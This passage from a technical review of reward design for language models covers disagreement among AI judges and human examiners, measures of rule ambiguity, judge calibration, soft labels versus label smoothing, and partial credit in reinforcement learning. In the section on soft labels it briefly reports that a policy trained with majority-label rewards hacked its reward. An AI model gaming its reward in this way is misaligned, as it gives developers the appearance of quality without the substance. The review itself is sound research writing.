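These six graders agreed that the conclusions were correct and that the section was missing, but they disagreed about what the omission meant for the quality of the reasoning. For the first essay, examiner A considered the reasoning unusable, B and C considered it good, and the three AI judges considered it acceptable. The average scores were close, 5.3 for the examiners and 5.7 for the AI judges, even though the examiners disagreed sharply and the AI judges agreed.

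The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. They calculated it for the examiners and for the three AI judges in the table:

| Essays | Examiners | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 5 on the director's authority | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The 10 on the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |

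The examiners were therefore as consistent as the AI judges except where the regulation had a gap. A vague boundary between "acceptable" and "good" reasoning would probably not, on its own, separate marks by more than a point or two. Marks of 1 and 8 look more like the result of two different rules about missing citations. Discussing a few practice essays beforehand might have led the examiners to adopt one of those rules, but the researchers deliberately skipped this step to see how the examiners interpreted the regulation on their own.

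None of the 26 AI judges applied examiner A's interpretation. On the three disputed essays, 22 gave an average of at least 5 points, three gave between 3 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, averaging 2.3. The 22 included models of every size, price and developer in the test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe them as "in or near" the range of B and C. That is a little generous, since several marks in the table are lower than any B or C gave.

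They also point out that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this one-sidedness likely. A judge that graded like A would agree less with the panel, so a developer choosing the judge with the highest agreement would discard it. A policy trained with one of the remaining judges would lose only part of its reward for omitting the decisive section, though one examiner in three thinks the omission ruins the answer.

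The study is too small to establish how many examiners would side with A. It covers 15 essays, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the disagreement comes from one strict examiner and three essays. Still, it shows that high agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that a rule has only one reasonable interpretation.

### Interpretations that the score hides

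Someone who sees only a mark of 5.5 cannot tell that the regulation had a gap. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the term should mean. Their use of "ambiguity" includes vagueness. One harm they list is that borderline cases disappear from view because the model puts each of them into a definite category.

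A 2023 law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book. A list of books to remove does not show which were clear violations and which were close calls.

People and institutions also settle vague terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat language models differently. A single model answers huge numbers of questions, so it repeats any tendency in its interpretations many times. Users often take its answer as final, whereas they might treat a colleague's answer as one opinion. Courts and other institutions usually have known procedures, named decision-makers and ways to appeal, which a model's answer lacks.

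They accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples and does not measure how often these harms occur.

The first and third reasons apply strongly to reward design. An exam candidate can contest a mark, but a policy in training moves toward whatever interpretation the judge applies over thousands of attempts. Asking the judge to explain its scores helps somewhat. In the bar exam study, every explanation the three main AI judges gave for the disputed essays named the missing section, so a reader could at least find the issue. But explanations can leave out the decisive assumption. GPT-6.1-sol's often did when it picked a winner under a rubric that did not determine one.

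### Measuring the ambiguity of a rule

A developer can also look for unclear criteria before training begins. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose to measure the ambiguity of a rule by how much people disagree when they apply it to specific cases. Their method, DELTA, asks each rater two questions about every case: whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who answers only "permits" counts as 1, one who answers only "prohibits" counts as 0, and one who answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both counts as 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all raters, the disagreement about the case is

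$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

The chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict is $2\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, which is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

If ten raters judge a 230-word summary against the rule "about 200 words", and five score it 1 and five score it 0, the average is 0.5 and $d$ is 1. If all ten score it 0.5, the result is the same. But $d$ splits exactly into a part from indecision within each rater and a part from differences between raters. All of the first panel's disagreement is between raters, and all of the second's is within them. Asking two questions therefore distinguishes a split panel from an undecided one, which a single forced choice does not.

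A rule's score is the average of $d$ over all the cases, so it depends on which cases the developer chooses. If all ten raters accept a 203-word summary, reject a 400-word one and split evenly on a 230-word one, "about 200 words" scores 0.33. Replacing the 400-word summary with a 240-word one that three raters accept raises the score to 0.61. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to compare rules on the same cases with the same raters. A developer could use them to choose between several wordings of a criterion. "Between 180 and 220 words" would score 0 on these cases if the raters counted correctly, but that would not make it the better rule for the client's purpose.

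Collecting so many human judgments is expensive, so the researchers also built an automated version. GPT-5 writes difficult cases, preferably ones that comply with one rule and violate a similar one, and describes raters with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers as each rater. The researchers usually used 30 simulated raters and at most 50 to 60 cases.

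The automated scores had a substantial positive correlation with human raters' scores on university speech policies, the only subject on which the two were compared. In another test, the method distinguished rules that sounded clear but divided raters from rules that sounded ambiguous but on which raters agreed. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each rule was did not work.

The main doubt is whether simulated raters disagree as much as real people do. In early tests, models given only a rater's identity produced a narrow range of answers, so the researchers had them first write a paragraph about that person's values and concerns. If simulated raters still converge, as the AI judges of the bar exam did, the method will miss the kind of disagreement the examiners had.

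Different AI systems or people may also reach different verdicts when they apply the same written principles. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues that reconstructed such principles, or "constitutions", from data on people's preferences. Those applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

### Consistency and calibration of AI judges' scores

A single AI judge can also give the same response different scores, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate the responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The share of ratings that matched the judge's most frequent score for that response ranged from 40–50% for the least consistent judges to 70–80% for the most consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025),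 in *Rating Roulette*, also found low consistency between runs, and call the ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". The models that Girrbach and colleagues tested are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact percentages may no longer be typical.

A developer can remove the randomness in an AI judge's scores by always taking the judge's most probable answer. The judge then gives the same item the same score every time, but this does not make the score more accurate.

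The judges also used only a small part of the scale. Each prompt came with a better and a worse response, and some judges gave even the worse ones an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues call such ratings poorly calibrated, since they do not spread out enough to reflect differences in quality. (A score that is supposed to be a probability is calibrated in a stricter sense if, for example, half of the responses with a score of 0.5 turn out to be successes.)

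Bunched scores lead to ties. Llama 3 70B, one of the better judges, was compared with GPT-4's preferences on two scales:

| Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The finer scale reduced the number of ties, but it also increased the number of pairs in the wrong order.

Both problems matter for training. If the judge gives one of four equally good responses 7 out of 10 and the others 8, GRPO penalizes that one as heavily as it would a complete failure among three full successes.

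A better score is the mean of the judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each before picking one. If a judge gives a probability of 0.55 to a rating of 8 and 0.45 to a rating of 3, its most probable rating is 8, but the mean is 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.75. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean did better than the most probable rating in every setting it tested. The mean doesn't vary randomly for a given response, and it rarely produces ties.

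The probability a judge gives to "yes" can be a poor measure of how good a response is. Girrbach and colleagues asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. These scores were good at picking the better of two responses. But most were close to 0 or 1, so few responses got a middle score that would mark them as borderline. The scores also matched human and GPT-4 ratings on a five-point scale much less well than the mean rating did.

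The mean has the same limitation as a panel's average, because 5.75 can also come from a judge nearly certain the rating should be 6. A developer who wants to find borderline items, perhaps to send to a person, needs to keep the whole distribution.

A judge whose scores track human ratings fairly well can still be of little use in training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg used a judge to pick the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from the judge scoring responses higher on prompts that tend to get better responses. Differences between prompts do not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt, and GRPO ignores them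 too.

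## Soft labels and label smoothing in reward model training

Suppose ten raters compare two summaries of the same report. Summary A covers all five main findings in 230 words, while Summary B covers only four in 200 words. Six raters prefer A and four prefer B. To train a reward model on this comparison, a developer has to turn the votes into a target probability of preferring A, which the model should learn to predict.

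If 60% of raters prefer summary A to summary B, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6. Label smoothing moves every majority label toward 0.5 by the same amount, for instance from 1 to 0.9. The choice of label affects how far apart the reward model will score the two summaries.

### From a target to a difference in reward

In the Bradley-Terry model, every response has a hidden strength, and the raters' choices are a noisy reflection of it, as Lambert explains. If the rewards of A and B are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the margin $m = r_A - r_B$:

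$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and larger margins give probabilities closer to 1.

Training adjusts the rewards to make a loss as small as possible. For a target $t$, the loss is

$$L(m) = -t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(m))$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - t$. When the predicted probability is below the target, the derivative is negative, so a larger margin lowers the loss. When the prediction is above the target, a smaller margin does. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(m) = t$, which gives

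$$m = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A target of 0.6 leads to a margin of log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a target of 0.9 leads to a margin of log 9, or about 2.20. With a target of 1, the derivative is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative for every $m$, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart however large the margin already is. The size of the derivative falls from 0.1 at a margin of 2.20 to 0.01 at 4.60, but it never reaches zero.

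This calculation treats each pair separately, but a real reward model has to fit all its pairs with one reward per response. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to a third summary, C, the two margins of about 0.405 add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If the true share is 55%, no three rewards can match all three shares, so training produces rewards that fit them only approximately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss.

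### One target for all pairs, or one for each

The following table gives the margin with the lowest loss for three pairs on which the ten raters disagree to different extents.

| Raters who prefer A | Majority label | Smoothing by 0.1 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | No limit | 2.20 | No limit |
| 9 of 10 | No limit | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 6 of 10 | No limit | 2.20 | 0.41 |

Label smoothing stops the margins from growing forever, but it sets the same margin whether raters disagree about a pair or all agree. Soft labels set a smaller margin for pairs that raters disagree about.

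A derivation by Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, makes the difference easy to see. They show that smoothing by an amount $\epsilon$ is the same as training on the majority label with a penalty on the margin:

$$L(m) = -\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\, m$$

The same algebra works for a soft label, with $1 - t$ in place of $\epsilon$. Smoothing by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 per unit of margin to every pair. With soft labels, the penalty per unit of margin equals the share of raters who dissented, which is 0.4 for the 6–4 split and zero for a unanimous vote.

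A smoothed label thus doesn't show which cases are borderline. A reward model may still learn some of this from the rest of the data. If the majority favors the longer summary in some of the many pairs resembling A and B, and the shorter one in others, the conflicting labels will keep the margins small. That information comes from the variation between pairs, not from smoothing.

A uniform target makes sense if label errors are random. If every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a model that predicts 0.9 for each one is exactly right. Borderline cases don't fit this assumption, because disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs.

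### From image labels to preferences

Researchers used both methods for image classification before developers applied them to preferences. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. In 2019, Müller and colleagues found that it improved calibration but erased information about which classes resemble each other, so a smoothed classifier was a worse teacher for a second network trained to imitate it.

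Peterson and colleagues took the other approach the same year. They collected about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, a dataset known as CIFAR-10H, and trained classifiers on the share of people who chose each label. If some people labeled a blurry animal a cat and others a dog, the training target included both answers. These classifiers generalized better to new images than ones trained on single labels.

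Few preference datasets have fifty votes per item, and vote shares from small panels are noisy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share from $n$ randomly chosen raters as $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true share in the population. If 60% of the population prefers response A, the share from five raters has a standard deviation of about 0.22. About 32% of such panels would have a majority for B, and 8% would prefer A unanimously. A unanimous vote gives a label of 1, which sets no limit on the reward margin even though the pair is contested.

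*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested whether this noise matters on CIFAR-10H. One of its methods draws a single vote per image for each pass through the data, so an image with a 6–4 split gets one label in 60% of passes and the other in 40%. On average, this produces the same loss as the soft label. The method did better than training on the shares directly when there were only a few votes per image, and equally well with the full set of votes. Single votes are thus no worse than soft labels as long as the developer keeps all of them, since replacing them with the majority answer loses the information about how the votes were split.

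Smoothing reached preference training largely through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, and its reward for a response measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023), which changes the target from 1 to $1 - \epsilon$ to allow for a small probability $\epsilon$ that a label is wrong. With a target of 1, the margin between the two responses' rewards can grow without limit, and the penalty that should keep the policy close to its starting point loses its effect. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that conservative DPO avoids this problem.

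### Tests of smoothing on preference data

The results since then are mixed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three preference datasets, first with the original labels and then after reversing a random 20% or 40% of them. The table gives the average accuracy across five tests in picking the preferred response. The last column is for their own method, in which two reward models choose training pairs for each other and leave out those that look unreliable.

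| Labels reversed | No smoothing | Smoothing | Leaving out unreliable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 68.2% |

Label smoothing made no difference on average with the original labels, although it helped in some tests and hurt in others. It improved results by about two points when a fifth of the labels were wrong, but worsened them by about one point when two fifths were wrong.

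The original labels also contain errors and disagreement. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in open datasets may have unreliable labels. One possible explanation for the null result is that smoothing suits random errors, like the artificial ones, while natural disagreement is concentrated in hard pairs.

The same study also trained policies directly with DPO and compared them with a policy trained by the study's own method. With the original labels, the study's policy beat ordinary DPO in 34% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and lost 28%. Against conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, it won 58% and lost 12%. Conservative DPO did worse against it than ordinary DPO did in five of six settings, including both benchmarks with 20% of labels reversed. The exception was MT-Bench with 40% reversed.

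Wang and colleagues report small gains from smoothing in generative reward models, which read two responses and output "A" or "B". Smoothing raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.5% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The effect was larger in their full method, where the model first learns to generate pairs of responses from unlabeled data. Smoothing raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model trained this way, with 3 billion parameters, from 82.1% to 83.6%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 worked best in the full method, and larger values lowered accuracy.

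They also trained policies with the reward models. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a baseline model's in 6.8% of cases without label smoothing and 8.8% with it. A method that hardly changes accuracy on preference pairs may therefore still change the reward in ways that matter for training.

An odd result in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) suggests the same conclusion. A DPO variant that corrects for wrong labels did better than ordinary DPO, even when the researchers had deliberately reversed about 27% of the labels. They liken this to label smoothing and suggest that noise may reduce overfitting, but they had not yet tested it on a larger dataset. None of these studies shows that smoothing helps a reward model recognize a borderline pair.

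### Soft labels against majority labels

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft and majority labels on four datasets with several votes on each pair. The votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 come from humans, while those in PersonalLLM come from ten other reward models. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded every pair with an even split.

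The table shows results on RewardBench for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

| Training data and model size | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | Brier, majority | Brier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 58.6% | 44.7% | 0.310 | 0.264 |
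| HelpSteer2, 1B | 73.5% | 72.2% | 0.198 | 0.204 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 64.8% | 69.1% | 0.252 | 0.222 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 68.6% | 71.3% | 0.270 | 0.239 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 69.0% | 72.6% | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 85.1% | 87.1% | 0.141 | 0.130 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in four of the six rows and a better Brier score in five. In the first row, they made the small model less overconfident and improved its Brier score, but its accuracy was below chance. With majority labels, the model was more accurate but so overconfident that a constant answer of 50% would have had a better Brier score.

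On a second benchmark, PPE-P, which uses human preferences, soft labels again gave better Brier scores in five of six cases, though one improvement was negligible. Accuracy was almost the same. Soft labels therefore improve calibration more clearly than accuracy. RewardBench is also a poor test of soft labels' main purpose, because its pairs have verifiable winners and a model gains nothing there by giving contested pairs a small margin.

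Fang and colleagues then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, and scored its answers with a larger reward model. The two kinds of label did about equally well when the reward models only chose the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another policy gradient algorithm, the policy trained with majority labels soon got worse because it hacked the reward. The researchers confirmed that soft labels had produced smaller margins. The larger margins from majority labels may be part of why the policy got worse, because they increase the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The result comes from one dataset, and people did not score the answers.

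An earlier experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found a larger effect. They took a strong reward model's probability for each pair as the true share of raters, and generated four kinds of label from it. One was the probability itself. The others rounded it at random to five levels, three levels or a plain 0 or 1, in such a way that the average label stayed correct. On RewardBench, the average accuracy over five training runs was:

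| Label | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle level. Liu and colleagues also prove that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. But each of their plain labels was a single random vote, which is noisier than a majority vote. The exact probabilities came from a model that topped the RewardBench ranking at the time, so part of the gain may come from imitating a better model, and real raters cannot report an exact probability.

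A second experiment suggests that borderline pairs are worth keeping. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and replaced some of the clear pairs with ties, using a target of 0.5. Up to three quarters of the data could be ties without much change in accuracy on RewardBench, and accuracy on data like the training set rose slightly. When every pair was a tie, the model learned nothing, because giving every response the same reward fits ties perfectly.

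Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on ambiguous pairs did harm. They identified the pairs on which the reward model's loss fluctuated most during training, many of which people also find hard to tell apart. When a reward model was trained only on these pairs, the resulting policy won 25% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 47%. With a reward model trained on reliable pairs, the policy won 41% and lost 22%. The two findings are compatible because Zhang's ambiguous pairs were labeled with one response as the winner, which is misleading, whereas a target of 0.5 describes such pairs correctly.

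### How much better, not how many agree

A soft label measures agreement among raters, not the size of the difference between two responses. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one has 225 words and the other has 230. All ten raters may prefer the one closer to 200 words, even if they consider the difference trivial. The soft label is then 1, and training pushes the rewards apart without limit. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that larger differences produce more agreement, and this pair violates that assumption.

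Some datasets therefore ask raters how much better the preferred response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares three ways to use the answers. Llama 2's developers subtracted an adaptive margin $\mu$, which is larger for stronger preferences, from the difference in reward:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_A - r_B - \mu)$$

HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on preference strength. Another option is to assign soft labels to the preference levels, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from strongest to weakest.

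The three formulas have different effects. The first two push the scores apart more strongly for clear preferences, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even when one response is only slightly better. Only the soft labels set a finite target margin, from 2.94 for the strongest preference to 0.62 for the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* criticizes all three because their numbers are chosen by hand, without a model of how raters pick a level. It proposes a statistical model that learns the thresholds between levels from the data.

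Liu and colleagues would instead define the levels in the instructions to raters, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population prefers the response. This makes the conversion to a soft label exact if raters can estimate such shares, but it asks them to estimate other people's opinions instead of judging quality. A rater who compares the 225- and 230-word summaries would have to answer that nearly everyone prefers the shorter one, and could no longer report that the difference is tiny.

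Adaptive margins can also be set without human ratings of preference strength. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin et al., 2025) trained a reward model for role-playing dialogue with a margin that depends on the model's own confidence. The margin is larger when the reward model, which can still generate text, assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The method ranked responses 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model. But it also added training pairs that the model had selected or rewritten from unlabeled data, so the margin may account for only part of the gain.

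However, a model can strongly favor a response even when raters are split on it. The adaptive margin then increases the push, whereas a soft label would reduce it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar danger in letting a single reward model select its own training data, which reinforces the model's errors.

### Reward models that output more than one number

With one reward per response, a Bradley-Terry model can represent a 6–4 split only by a small margin. But raters might split because two responses are almost equally good, or because they are very different and people disagree about which difference matters. Some reward models therefore output a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. If the rewards follow bell curves, the probability that a rater prefers A is

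$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 0.6 requires the fraction in the brackets to be about 0.25. If both standard deviations are 1, the means differ by 0.36. If both are 5.6, the means differ by 2.

Comparisons alone cannot determine which of these is correct because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. They solve this with two "anchors", labels that record whether a response on its own exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1 must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation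 is 2.

In a simulation where the researchers knew the true values, the anchors allowed the model to recover both the mean and the variance. On real data, the results depended on the dataset. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.6% for the soft-label Bradley-Terry model, 78.3% for a model with a mean and a variance, and 81–83% with anchors. With HelpSteer2, all of them scored between 87% and 89%. With the 1-billion-parameter model, adding a variance without anchors lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets.

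The anchor labels came from another reward model or from an AI judge, so the anchored models had information the others lacked. One source of anchors scored 93% on RewardBench by itself. The comparison does not separate the benefit of modeling the variance from that of these extra labels. If the variance is reliable, a developer could use it to lower the reward of contested responses.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model output a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A gets a 2 or a 3 with equal probability, and B a 1 or a 2, A wins in three of the four combinations and ties in one, so it beats B with probability 0.75. Such a model could also distinguish a response that everyone finds middling from one that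 divides people. On a scale from 1 to 9, it could put all the probability on 5 for the first and split it between 2 and 8 for the second.

But each training pair still has one labeled winner, and the loss falls whenever the winner's probability shifts toward higher scores and the loser's shifts toward lower ones. As with majority labels, any spread that reflects disagreement has to come from conflicting labels on similar pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. The models differ in more than their output format, so this gap does not show how much the distribution contributed.

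The study also used labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to levels of quality. The average was 73.9% with these labels, slightly lower than without them. The labels hardly affect how well the model ranks responses, but they give a single rating a meaning that a Bradley-Terry reward lacks.

### Success and disagreement in a single target

A preference between two responses does not show whether either succeeded. Suppose the task is to write a summary of about 200 words. If raters are evenly split between summaries of 203 and 204 words, which both clearly meet the target, the best reward margin is 0. The best margin is also 0 if they are evenly split between summaries of 390 and 400 words, which are both clearly too long. Similarly, a pair with a soft label of 0.6 can be two successes, two failures or two borderline cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from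 Preferences* points out that Bradley-Terry scores therefore provide no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response.

Labels on single responses can supply such a threshold, but only if they refer to the specification. Fang and colleagues' anchors do not, because their thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training scores. If most of the training responses were failures, a response in the top quarter could also be a failure.

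Another option is to compare every response with a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues compute rewards from the probability that a response beats a reference response, and in reinforcement learning they use the policy's most likely answer as the reference. A reward of 0.5 then means that the response is as good as what the policy would usually write. If the reference were instead a summary that the client considers barely acceptable, 0.5 would indicate borderline success.

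The 6–4 vote on summaries A and B may also combine vagueness about the length, errors such as overlooking the fifth finding, and different values, such as caring more about brevity than completeness. The soft label leads to a margin of 0.41 in every case, but the right target depends on the cause. If the four votes for B are errors, the target should be close to 1. If they reflect vagueness, a small margin describes the pair fairly. If they reflect different values, a small margin fits neither group, since six people clearly want A and four clearly want B.

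*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) considers soft labels especially appropriate where preferences are subjective and disagreement is legitimate. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates that, for questions with a right answer, a vote share of 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance of being right. If six of ten raters agree and the four dissenters tend to be the careless ones, the majority may be right far more than 60% of the time.

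*PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to separate some of these causes during training. It treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie, estimates the probability of each from the policy's current margin, and mixes three losses accordingly. In principle this distinguishes errors from near-ties, but the estimate again depends on the model being trained. The method also has no category for cases where two groups have definite but opposite preferences.

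In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) address that case by training several reward models instead of one. For each pair, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A should match the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A, and the rest should prefer B. Each reward model could then be used to train its own policy. They prove that a small set of reward models can match the raters' shares closely on average.

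Even a reward model that matched the vote shares perfectly would not show which raters disagreed. If two response pairs both split 6–4, the same four people may have dissented each time, or a different four. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares, so no training method can recover the right mixture from the shares alone. A developer who wants to know why raters disagree has to collect more information with the votes, for example by recording who cast each one and letting raters mark both responses as acceptable.

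## Partial credit in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable parts

Most experiments on graded credit in reinforcement learning use tasks whose parts a program can check, such as code with ten unit tests. A solution that passes five of the tests is partially complete rather than borderline, because it is clear which tests it fails. The 230-word summary, by contrast, has no failed part to fix.

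Some of the results should apply to vague criteria, because the policy update does not depend on the reason for a reward. If a reward of 0.5 for half-finished programs can slow down learning, so can a reward of 0.5 for borderline summaries. Other results depend on the parts of the task, for instance on whether a model can earn credit for one part while ignoring the rest. These results are weaker evidence about vagueness, because a criterion like "about 200 words" has no separate parts.

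### When no attempt succeeds

The main argument for partial credit is that a binary reward teaches nothing when every attempt fails, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

The table shows this chance for group sizes of 8, 32 and 96, which are typical of the experiments below.

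| Success rate per response | Group of 8 | Group of 32 | Group of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 9% |

A binary reward can work even when the model rarely succeeds, because training uses thousands of prompts. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to solve competition problems in less common programming languages. Before training, only 158 of its roughly 172,000 Fortran programs (about 0.09%) passed the tests. The reward was zero for the first several training steps, yet training with a binary reward raised the model's score on a separate set of Fortran problems from 0% to 15%. The training prompts included advice on common Fortran mistakes, which probably helped the model achieve its first successes. Two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters,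 did not improve when trained on the same collection of problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

Partial credit can also make use of groups in which every response fails. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined an answer checker for mathematics with a reward model. The checker decides whether an answer is right. The reward model then ranks the right answers among themselves and the wrong answers among themselves:

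$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha x & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta x & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest in each set is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers get between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a right one. But the rewards in a group of wrong answers now differ, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which turns these small differences into advantages of normal size.

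They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems, either with answers that a program can easily check or with answers in awkward formats. The table gives average accuracy on both types of test. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
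|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Both | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Checker only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Both | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The combined reward had the best average in every comparison, and again with a second model. A further test suggests that ranking the wrong answers was especially useful. On one of the hard-to-check tests, accuracy was 62.2% without ranking, 65.2% when the reward model ranked only the right answers, 68.4% when it ranked only the wrong ones, and 73.2% when it ranked both.

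Credit for partial success may not explain the whole gain. A reward model doesn't count how many steps of a solution are correct, and some of the answers that a checker rejects are right. On problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, the best checker that Tao and colleagues tried accepted only 68% of the correct answers. A higher reward for a rejected answer can therefore reflect uncertainty about whether it is correct, rather than partial completion.

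### How a mediocre response can crowd out a better one

The strongest theoretical case against partial credit comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyze a simple policy with one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Each response has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. If training on one response does not directly affect the logits of the others, each logit changes at the rate

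$$\text{rate}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

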